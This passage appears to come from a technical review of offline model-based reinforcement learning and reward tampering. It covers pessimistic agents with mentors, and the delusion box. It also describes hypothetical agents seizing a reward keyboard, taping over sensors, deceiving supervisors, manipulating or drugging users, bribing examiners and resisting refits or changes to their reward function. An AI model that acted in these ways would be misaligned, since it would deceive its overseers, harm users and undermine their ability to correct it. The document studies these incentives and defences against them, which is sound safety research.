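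Later work by Ni and colleagues supports the diagnosis. They extended the analysis to agents that act on their whole history and found the same overestimation when rollouts stopped too early. Their algorithm has no uncertainty penalty and bootstraps from the critic wherever a rollout stops. The table shows its average score at progressively lower uncertainty thresholds for stopping a rollout, given as percentiles of the uncertainty in the dataset.

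| Tasks | 100th (maximum) | 99.9th | 99th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

In NEUBAY, a stricter threshold made the critic's estimates far too high, even though it should have helped if model error were the main danger. A stricter threshold keeps rollouts where the model is most certain. In MOReL's hopper test, a strict threshold left the estimated return too low. The results differ because MOReL assigns a fixed low value after a rollout stops, while NEUBAY uses the critic's estimate. Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the loosest threshold, so the table may exaggerate the decline. The smaller drop in AntMaze suggests that the harm from early stopping varies between environments.

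*Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) reached a compatible result with a different algorithm. Neural fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly trains a value function on its own estimates, succeeded in only 3.8% of its iterations on the paper's benchmark. Replacing those estimates with returns from model rollouts made learning far more robust, so on that task the learned model predicted future returns better than the bootstrapped values did.

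Model error can still do harm. Sims and colleagues note that edge-of-reach states are the dominant problem on the main offline benchmarks because the models there are highly accurate, but that both problems may occur together elsewhere. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) argue that many existing methods, including MOReL and RAVL, rely on heuristics suited to those benchmarks, whose data contain little variety in behaviour.

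In the maze, the problem comes entirely from model error. The data covers the cell beyond the wall well, and RAVL's critics all learn its correct value, so taking the lowest of their estimates changes nothing and the robot drives at the wall. A halt state would stop it if the detector marked the move as unknown.

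## Pessimism, neutrality and optimism about the unobserved

Halt states and uncertainty penalties both assume the worst about whatever the data leave open. The maze robot's log, for example, fits two models of the untried door equally well, one in which it is unlocked and one in which it is locked. An agent can plan for the worse of the two, average over them or assume the better one:

pessimism: max over π of [ min over m in M of V_m(π) ]
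neutrality: max over π of Σ P(m | h) V_m(π), summed over the models m
optimism: max over π of [ max over m in M of V_m(π) ]

Here M is a set of models that fit the history h, V_m(π) is the value of policy π in model m, and P(m | h) is the probability the agent assigns to m after h.

Suppose a robot tries the door. If the door is unlocked, the robot reaches the goal in 5 steps. If the door is locked, the robot turns back and takes the long route, arriving after 10 steps.

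| Plan | Value if unlocked | Value if locked |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Try the door, turn back if it is locked | 0.590 | 0.349 |

A pessimistic robot compares the lowest values, 0.478 and 0.349, and takes the long route. A neutral robot tries the door if it assigns a probability above about 54% to the door being unlocked. An optimistic robot tries the door however small that probability is, as long as the set contains a model in which the door is unlocked.

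Optimism is mainly a way to explore. The R-Max algorithm, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, plans as if every action it has tried too few times led to the highest possible reward forever. This is the reverse of MOReL's halt state. The agent then either finds the reward or records a transition that corrects its model. An offline learner never gets that correction. Ni and colleagues mention that an optimistic version of MOPO did well on recordings of a half-cheetah moving at random but worse on other D4RL tasks.

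An optimistic agent that learns online can correct its model, but it may not survive doing so. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that any agent guaranteed to eventually learn the best policy in any environment must at some point try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised pessimist for environments in which the next observation may depend on the entire history. At each step, the agent does the following:

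1. It updates the probability of every world model in a countable set, using Bayes' rule.
2. It goes down the list from the most probable model and keeps models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β.
3. It finds the lowest value that any kept model gives to each policy, and selects the policy for which this pessimistic value is highest.
4. It either takes that policy's next action or defers to a mentor, who chooses the action instead. The mentor can be a person or a policy that is known to be safe.

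Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.85 the agent keeps the first two, and with β = 0.95 it keeps the first three. A higher β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

The agent needs the mentor because pessimism discourages it from exploring. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples one world model and one mentor model according to their probabilities, then calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time, while the value of the agent's own policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

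The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives a reward of 1/2. For any β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

### Events that have never happened

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that a program could detect from the agent's actions and observations. It limits the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E:

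P(the agent causes E before the mentor does) ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The proof compares the true environment, μ, with a second model, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. The prior probability of μ_E is w(μ_E).

Until E happens, the two models predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can make μ_E less probable relative to μ. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will therefore probably keep μ_E in its set until E happens. Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent takes another action if one has a positive pessimistic value and otherwise defers to the mentor.

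The model μ_E serves the same purpose as a halt state, but nobody has to define E or train a detector for it. If the robot has never driven off a ledge, one of its models predicts that doing so would end all reward, whether or not the designer thought of ledges. Nothing in the robot's history can refute that model.

The drawback is that β must be very close to 1. If μ_E starts with a probability of 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would give both the true environment and μ_E a higher starting probability.

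The results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent's set of world models contains the true environment, and its set of mentor models contains the real mentor.
- The set of world models includes everything a computer could simulate within certain limits of time and memory, and checking for E fits within those limits.
- Real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so an outcome of zero is worse than anything the agent has experienced.

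Ruling out a catastrophe also requires assuming that the mentor would never cause it. This assumption is stronger than it seems, because the mentor takes over in situations the agent helped create. In the coin example, let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% sure that the choices favour the better action. Fair tosses would rarely lead to E, but with the agent involved, E is certain to happen eventually. By the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that brings E about, so the mentor probably will.

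### Why a pessimist leaves the reward channel alone

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model that fits the history, the reward is whatever number someone types, while in a more benign model it is how satisfied the operators are. The agent could find out which model is right by seizing the keyboard.

Let honest work earn 0.5 per step, with γ = 0.9 and rewards counted from step 1. Suppose seizing the keyboard takes no time and earns 1 per step if the reward is the typed number. If the reward is satisfaction, the agent earns nothing for one step, and the operators then let it go back to work.

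| Plan | Value if the typed number counts | Value if satisfaction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Seize the keyboard, return to work if that fails | 9 | 4.05 |

A neutral agent runs the test if it gives the keyboard model a probability above about 9%, because the test risks little reward and could bring more for a long time. If the operators never forgave the attempt, the threshold would be 50%. A pessimist that keeps both models compares 4.05 for testing with 4.5 for working, so it continues to work.

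The argument depends on the benign model being in the set. If β is too low for the agent to keep that model, the lowest value for seizing the keyboard becomes 9, and the pessimist seizes it too. Cohen and Hutter recommend taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

### Computational cost and excessive caution

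The agent is an ideal that nobody could run with a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter consider it tractable only when the set is very simple. Engineers instead use ensembles of a few neural networks. These ensembles leave out most of the models that the proof relies on, and their networks can all make the same mistake.

The theorem also covers harmless events, so a robot that avoids everything unprecedented won't be the first to open a useful door. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the same caution can stop an agent from performing better than any of its mentors could.

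Their own agent, a successor to the 2020 design, is cautious because it averages over its models' predictions. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it can gain little from trying anything new and could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected average reward falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, that average is at most 1 − (L+1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to bring in the mentor.

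Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for a given event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. This is stronger than the earlier guarantee, which holds only with high probability. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the length of the shortest program that detects the event, so ten more bits require an L about a thousand times as large.

A larger L may also make the agent defer to the mentor more often. The expected number of steps on which it defers because of low value is at most L/(1−γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the starting probability of the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.9 and w = 0.001, this limit is about 69,000 steps. The agent also defers at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

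This agent isn't computable either. It might also build a second agent without the same restraint, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

### A slot machine that nobody tried

Ni and colleagues argue for neutrality using a two-armed bandit. One arm pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. When an ensemble was fitted to these data, its members' estimates were close together for the recorded arm but varied about ten times as much for the other.

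An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls the recorded arm, however good the other one is. The neutral agent had no penalty and trained on the full range of estimates. In tests of 100 pulls, it tried the unrecorded arm for a while and then settled on whichever arm seemed better. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the unrecorded arm was worse and clearly more when that arm was better.

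The gain is larger than the loss because the agent can stop a failed experiment early and keep a successful discovery. Suppose the unrecorded arm wins either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and ten pulls are enough to tell which. If the arm is bad, the agent wins 2 of those ten pulls, switches back to the recorded arm, and wins 45 of the other 90, for 47 in total. If the arm is good, the agent keeps pulling it and wins 80 of 100. The average is 63.5, compared with 50 for staying with the recorded arm. A pessimistic agent considers only the worst case, and it stays with the recorded arm because 47 is less than 50.

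Most of this advantage comes from memory. A neutral agent that had to commit to one arm in advance would gain nothing, because the unrecorded arm also gives a reward half the time on average. Ni and colleagues therefore treat the unknown model as a hidden part of the state that stays fixed during an episode, and the agent can learn about it from its history.

### Neutral planning on 33 datasets

NEUBAY applies this idea to simulated robots. Its ensemble has 100 networks, and each imagined rollout uses one of them from start to finish. MBPO-style methods instead pick a network at random for each step. Keeping the same network gives the policy a consistent world, so what it learns early in a rollout still applies later. The policy's memory can span an entire episode.

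Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL. It had the best average score on seven, and three of those leads were statistically significant. They also counted how often it was among the best methods for different kinds of data:

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

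This pattern broadly fits the bandit, where neutrality helps if the recorded behaviour leaves a lot of room for improvement. But pessimistic methods still had the highest averages. On D4RL's running and hopping tasks, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and the best pessimistic method 83.6. In AntMaze, NEUBAY averaged only 28.8, against 64.9 for the best model-based method. Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset in the real environment, where competing methods were also tuned.

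A better test of neutrality is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and leave its other settings unchanged. The table shows average scores for different penalty strengths. The last column shows a version that has no penalty and a policy that sees only the current state. The last two rows leave out tasks with zero scores.

| Tasks | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
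| D4RL running and hopping | 80.1 | 79.8 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 64.7 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Strong penalties lowered the average in every row, although the comparison favours the version without a penalty because the researchers had tuned the other settings for it. The effect of the penalty also varied widely between datasets. On one medium-quality hopper dataset, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Memory greatly improved results in AntMaze but slightly lowered the NeoRL average, so adapting during an episode does not account for all of NEUBAY's success.

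### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

NEUBAY uses long rollouts instead of a penalty to prevent inflated values. On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. MBPO and its successors typically use rollouts of 1 to 20 steps.

Consider a rollout of H steps that starts from a recorded history. Applying the bootstrapping rule backwards along it gives the value at the start as

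r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^{H−1} r_H + γ^H × (the critic's estimate at the last step)

(Rewards here count from step 0.) The rewards come from the world model. The last term comes from the critic, which tends to overrate edge-of-reach states, and a longer rollout multiplies its error by a smaller number. If the critic overrates the last state by 100 and γ = 0.99, the starting value inherits the following error:

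| Rollout length | Error passed back to the start |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 95 |
| 64 steps | 53 |
| 256 steps | 7.6 |
| 512 steps | 0.6 |

The drawback is that the agent relies on many more of the model's predictions, which is worthwhile only if errors in the imagined rewards stay smaller than the critic's error would have been. NEUBAY's stopping rule helps limit the reward errors, because a rollout continues only while the networks' predictions agree.

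Adding layer normalisation to the networks also helps. It rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed size, which caps how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a test on half-cheetah data, predictions from networks without layer normalisation diverged after about 10 steps. The cap stops predictions from exploding but does not make them correct. For example, a network can stay within the cap and still predict that a robot moves through a wall one cell at a time.

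Using fewer networks also lowered the average score on D4RL's running and hopping tasks, from 80.1 with 100 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

### Choosing an attitude

Possible mistakes affect the choice most when they are permanent. In the door example, a locked door meant three extra steps for the robot. Suppose instead that the door might open onto a stairwell, where a fall would wreck the robot. Trying the door is then worth 0.590 if the passage is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a neutral robot needs to be 81% sure of a safe passage instead of 54%.

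Averaging can therefore account for the risk of permanent damage, but only if the probabilities are about right. The share of networks in an ensemble that predict a fall is a poor estimate of the probability of a fall, because all the networks learned from the same data. This is a reason for pessimism where a mistake would be permanent, and Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties when safety is critical. A mentor can make such caution less limiting by demonstrating useful actions that the agent would not risk on its own.

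An agent can also combine attitudes. In the imitation method of Chen and colleagues, the main policy and the exploring policy use the same ensemble disagreement, u, with opposite signs:

reward for the main policy = d − 10u
reward for the exploring policy = d + 10uG

Here d measures how much the behaviour resembles the expert's, and G, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the main policy could recover. To compute G, the algorithm runs the main policy for five imagined steps from the end of an exploratory rollout and takes the highest resemblance score from the last three. G can be wrong because the same world model has to predict the recovery, starting from a state that its training data may barely cover. For example, it could predict that the agent can get back from a ledge when it can't.

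The quality of the data determines how much an agent can gain from trying something new. In Ni and colleagues' tests, heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets but made little difference on datasets that included expert behaviour, where an agent loses little by staying close to the good examples.

Neutrality and optimism also require an agent that can respond to what it finds after deployment. NEUBAY's policy does this through memory, with its parameters fixed, whereas R-Max has to update its model. An agent that can do neither gains no lasting benefit from an experiment. In the bandit with an unrecorded arm that wins 20% or 80% of the time, an agent with only one pull would have a 50% chance of winning with either arm, so a pessimist would lose nothing by choosing the arm it knows.

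## When the observations themselves are corrupted

False observations become part of an agent's history, so the agent can go wrong even if it searches only over its original channels, fits its model to everything it has recorded and updates its beliefs at every step. Suppose the maze robot earns 1 whenever its camera shows the goal, and it can use its first step to tape a picture of the goal over the lens. With γ = 0.9, it then earns 1 on every step from the second onwards, which is worth 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. If it instead drives round the wall and stays at the goal, it earns 1 on every step from the seventh onwards, which is worth only about 4.8.

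This is observation tampering, in which the robot changes its sensor's readings instead of the part of the world the sensor is meant to measure. The world model correctly predicts that the picture will fill the image and that the reward will arrive, so the robot isn't exploiting a model error, and more data would only confirm the prediction. An uncertainty penalty or a halt state might keep the robot from trying the tape if no logged run contains it, but a few recorded successes would remove that protection.

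### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied a general version of the tape. They placed a programmable filter, which they called a delusion box, between the world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program d for the box, and it receives

o = d(o_world)

where o_world is the observation that the world sends. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau then asked which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would reprogram it.

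| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, defined by observations, as early as possible | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of the next observation | Generates a sequence that is easy to predict |
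| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

An agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement learner gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since rewards never exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds if r̄ = 0.5. The goal seeker's threshold is much lower, because each step of delay halves what the goal is worth to it. If the box can show it the goal in one step and the real route takes seven, it uses the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 2^(1−7), or about 1.6%.

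The knowledge seeker has little reason to use the box, because everything the box shows comes from a program the agent wrote and reveals nothing about the world outside the box. Bill Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that this argument assumes the box cannot generate every observation at random with equal probability. The agent might still use a box that produced pure noise. An agent that seeks only knowledge also does not help a designer who wants it to collect diamonds.

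Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They also show that an agent with a delusion box need not become passive. The reinforcement learner falsifies only the reward and keeps the rest of each observation, so it still knows what is happening around it. In a simplified case, they showed that if the environment can rewrite this agent's program, which could end the supply of reward, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The goal seeker has to blind itself to use the box, so it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

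### The path from action to sensor to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering in a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid where the agent sees only four nearby tiles. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a lens. Another tile adds fake rocks. Trying to add a fifth fake object removes them all. The agent earns the most by filling its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

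A causal diagram shows where the incentive comes from:

action → sensor relationship → observation → reward

The sensor relationship is how the observation depends on the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent can have a reason to change something for the sake of reward only if, in the diagram, that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to its reward. The sensor relationship lies on such a path, so a standard reinforcement learner may have a reason to tamper with it. The diagram can't show that the learner does have one, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

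If someone tapes a picture over a robot's camera, the camera still correctly shows what is in front of its lens, but the image no longer depends on where the robot is. Turning the camera also changes how the image relates to the robot's location, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designer intended.

If the agent and the reward function share a sensor, a second path works against tampering:

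observation → next action → later reward

An agent needs accurate observations to act well, and a robot that covers its only camera can't see where it is going. Suppose the robot's battery lasts eight steps and the charger is at the goal. The blinded robot never finds the charger, so it earns reward only on steps 2 to 8, worth about 4.2. Driving to the goal is worth 4.8, so the robot leaves the camera uncovered. If the reward function has a separate camera, the robot can cover that one, find the charger with the other and collect the full 8.1. Using the same camera for navigation and reward weakens the incentive to tamper but doesn't remove it. With a battery that lasts 20 steps, the blinded robot earns about 7.0, which makes tampering the better choice again.

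### Computing reward from the whole history

A reward function could depend on the whole history of actions and observations instead of only the latest observation. It could then distinguish which deterministic policy the agent had followed so far. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy, so tampering gets no reward. In the grid, this function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. In the maze, it would reward the seven moves round the wall.

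But a designer who can write such a function already knows what the agent should do and could simply program it. A useful function has to recognise success however the agent achieves it. For the maze robot, it might add up the recorded moves and accept an image of the goal only if those moves lead there. Taping up a picture would then not be enough by itself. However, a robot that discovers its wheels can spin in place can make the right seven moves without going anywhere, then put up the picture. Everitt and colleagues regard history-based rewards as simple in concept but perhaps impractical. They also point out that a reward function cannot punish the agent once something else has replaced that function.

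### Computing reward from beliefs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that observations should inform the agent's beliefs and that reward should depend only on those beliefs. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h, weighing how well each model fits against its prior probability. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z), summed over the possible sequences z of hidden states

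If u(h, z) is 1 when the robot is at the goal and 0 otherwise, this belief-based reward is the probability that the robot is at the goal.

Suppose the robot puts the probability that it is at the goal at 1%. An uncovered camera shows the goal 99% of the time when the robot is there and 1% of the time when it is elsewhere, so one such image multiplies the odds by 99 and raises the probability to 50%. After the robot tapes a picture of the goal over the camera, the camera shows the goal wherever the robot is. The robot's history includes the taping, so its model takes this into account, the probability stays at 1%, and the reward is 0.01. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes what a person believes about the story but not about the real world.

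A designer must write the reward function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing it as a specification, such as a photograph and a description of the goal, which the agent later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The approach can't work when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Hibbard supports it with two worked examples rather than a general proof.

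Everitt and colleagues also require the reward function to interpret the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Correct interpretation is hard when the belief state is a vector of numbers inside a neural network.

The meaning of those numbers also has to stay the same. One model might represent 90% confidence in being at the goal as (0.9, 0.1), and a refitted model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the robot for staying away from the goal. An agent that foresees this may resist refitting, just as it may resist changes to its reward function, even though refitting would also correct its belief about the wall. An agent that ignores such changes when it plans has no reason to interfere with refitting.

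A belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises, and training pushes the model to track the task only if future observations may depend on it. In the grid, the agent can make its pictures fall off and see the real diamonds again, so predicting well requires keeping track of where they are. If the maze robot could never remove its tape, no later image would depend on the robot's location, so training the model to predict images would not push it to track that location. A designer can encourage informative observations by rewarding the agent only when the history makes it clear that it has finished the task.

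### Tampering or model error

Belief-based reward removes the incentive to fool the sensors but makes the agent's reward depend on its model being right. When the maze robot fails to drive through the wall, the camera normally corrects its belief. But suppose the robot can turn off the lights in one step. The image is then black, so nothing contradicts the model's prediction that the robot got through. After three more moves the robot believes it has reached the goal, although it is still stuck against the wall, and it receives a reward of nearly 1 on every step from the fourth onwards, for a return of about 6.6.

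A reward function based on the camera image would give no reward for a black image, but it would reward the taped picture. The agent would therefore have an incentive to tamper with its observations. Basing reward on the agent's model instead gives it an incentive to exploit the model's errors. The designer could withhold reward until a clear image confirms the agent's belief. But this requires a way to judge which images are trustworthy, and if the agent's own model does that, its errors can again affect the reward.

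In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die drying their hair. Any agent that plans with a model has this problem, but the two kinds of reward still differ. A sensor reward that is lower than predicted can expose a mistake in the model, but an agent that uses the same model to plan and to judge success may never see such a shortfall.

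### Rewards stored in movable blocks

Most simulated environments send reward to the agent through a channel it cannot tamper with. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a 3D environment without such a channel. It stored the feedback as the distance along one axis between two physical blocks, which the agent could pick up and carry. Moving one block corrupted the feedback until the system next wrote a value, while moving the other corrupted it permanently.

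The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and to unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. Three kinds of agent behaved differently:

- An agent trained on ordinary reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- An agent that learned to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, although in theory it could have tampered to make the demonstrations easier to copy.
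- An agent that received an estimate of each action's long-term value, and maximised only the next estimate, mostly collected apples. When it came close enough to a block to change the feedback at once, it picked the block up.

The last agent shows that looking only one step ahead limits tampering but does not eliminate it. The agent made no long trips to the blocks, but it did tamper when it happened to come across an opportunity. These results come from one simple task, in which moving a block affected the feedback far more than collecting an apple did.

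### Checking experience before learning from it

A more recent method decides which experiences an agent should learn from. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start with data that contain no tampering and use them to train a reward model and a critic. Their method (MCVL) then works as follows:

1. If a new transition's reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent learns from it as usual.
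2. Otherwise, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It simulates both resulting policies and scores them using the agent's current reward model and critic.
4. It keeps the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

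The agent judges a change in its behaviour by its current values, much as in simulation optimisation. Opryshko and colleagues tested the method, MCVL, on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The robots could earn false rewards from a hidden button or a failing sensor. Ordinary learners exploited these flaws, while MCVL agents did about as well on the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

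In one grid world, the agent can tamper with its own observations. It should water tomatoes, which dry out at random, but it can use a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. MCVL avoided the bucket only when the researchers simulated the two policies with a model that tracked the real tomatoes. If the simulation had also shown every tile as a watered tomato, the policy that used the bucket would have looked excellent. The researchers supplied the accurate model, so the result doesn't show that an agent could learn one. Everitt and colleagues' reasoning suggests that it might if it sometimes left the bucket and saw the dry tomatoes.

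Opryshko and colleagues also tried removing the check and training the agent on rewards from a fixed copy of the reward model instead of the corrupted signal. The resulting agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but the method failed where the model contained errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

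MCVL's guarantee depends on the same model. If the score of every relevant policy is within ε of its true value, the method never accepts a transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, but nothing ensures that ε is small. Without the initial clean data, the method did no better than an ordinary learner, and if the reward model already values the wrong behaviour, the check will allow more of it. The researchers simulated policies using the environment's true dynamics, except in one test with a learned model in a small grid.

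### Rewards from the world or from human judgement

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that rewards should come from the consequences of an agent's actions. They object to the common practice of having experts rate an answer before anyone has tried it, because an agent trained that way can't discover strategies that the experts underrate. Their "grounded" rewards are signals from the environment, such as a user's heart rate, an exam result or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Human reports can also be grounded if they are based on the result, as when someone rates a cake after eating it rather than after only reading the recipe.

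A single signal would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so they suggest a neural network that combines signals according to what the user wants. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would use the user's satisfaction to adjust the combination over time and correct mistakes. The agent would also plan with a world model that it keeps correcting from experience. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports their view that continuous interaction may improve safety, because agents could learn to notice unintended consequences and adapt.

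Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that reinforcement learning agents could become very powerful but rejects the proposal for controlling them. He points out that an agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If rewarded for the user's recorded sleep, it could drug the user, and if rewarded for Spanish exam results, it could bribe whoever runs the exam. User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that a clever way of choosing between combinations of signals doesn't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

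Silver discussed this kind of failure on a podcast that Byrnes quotes. Silver said that if a system started to cause people distress, their feedback would lead the system to choose a different combination of signals. He didn't claim to have the answers and called for much more research. Byrnes expects this sort of correction to work for a while, then fail once an agent can foresee it and plan around it.

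Byrnes also points out that many agents choose plans using a learned estimate of value, which may not match the reward function on plans they have never tried. This mismatch could help, because an agent might refuse to tamper just as a person may refuse an addictive drug that would feel very rewarding. MCVL relies on something similar. But the mismatch might also lead an agent to edit its reward function to protect what it currently values, and a correction afterwards would come too late.

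The paint shaker example has the same problem as the taped camera, because the agent can tamper with the sensor that feeds its reward function. A measured consequence is still better evidence than a guess about a recipe, so Silver and Sutton's proposal addresses bad predictions much better than tampering. Combining several signals could make tampering harder for a weak agent, because it would have to fake them all. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that every combination would be dangerous, but this rests on examples and assumes an agent capable enough to coerce people. Byrnes thinks that a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it yet.

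### A human judge with separate observations

Suppose a supervisor watches the maze from a balcony and assigns the reward. The tape now earns the robot nothing, because the supervisor can see that it hasn't moved. But the robot can now deceive the supervisor without losing any of its own information, for example by building a convincing copy of the goal near its starting point. Accurate beliefs don't prevent this, because the robot's reward depends on what the supervisor believes, even if the robot knows that it isn't at the goal.

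Kumar and colleagues give larger examples. An AI system that manages an economy might change how surveys measure unemployment instead of reducing unemployment. Owners who rely on automated tools to understand their company may see only what those tools report. A personal assistant might change its user's preferences until they are easier to satisfy.

A supervisor could rate each proposed action before the agent carries it out, so that the action can't influence its own rating. This is slow because the agent has to wait for every rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

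Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to any rating that arrives on that step.

| What the agent does | Rating received for "work" | Rating received for "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 1 | 0 |
| Tampers | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary agent receives ratings only for what it does. It gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. An agent with decoupled approval compares the two ratings within each row. Working is rated 1 higher than tampering in both rows, so on average the agent learns to work. In REALab, agents trained this way avoided tampering and still performed the task well.

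The method needs a supervisor who understands the long-term consequences of each action. In the experiments, this was a program with suitable knowledge. The method also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not. For example, a user might rate an assistant's action "suggest a walk" at 1 and "suggest a game" at 0. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the rating for games may rise to 2 while the rating for walks stays at 1. Asking about a randomly drawn action no longer helps, because the user now honestly prefers the game.

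## What a history of actions and observations cannot settle

A fact is unobservable if the agent would receive the same observations whether or not the fact was true, whatever the agent did. For example, if an assistant has got its user hooked on games, it cannot learn from the user's ratings whether the change was for the better, however many ratings it collects. The result of pushing the untried door in the maze is merely unobserved. No logged run includes it, but the robot could discover it with a single push.

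Bayes' rule shows why more experience doesn't help with an unobservable fact. For two hypotheses H_1 and H_2 and a history h,

P(H_1 | h) / P(H_2 | h) = [P(H_1) / P(H_2)] × [P(h | H_1) / P(h | H_2)]

If both hypotheses predict the same observations after every sequence of actions, the last ratio is always 1. An agent that starts out 70% sure of H_1 is still 70% sure after a million steps. This does no harm if the same behaviour is best under both hypotheses, but what counts as good may differ between them.

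### Rewards that stay hidden

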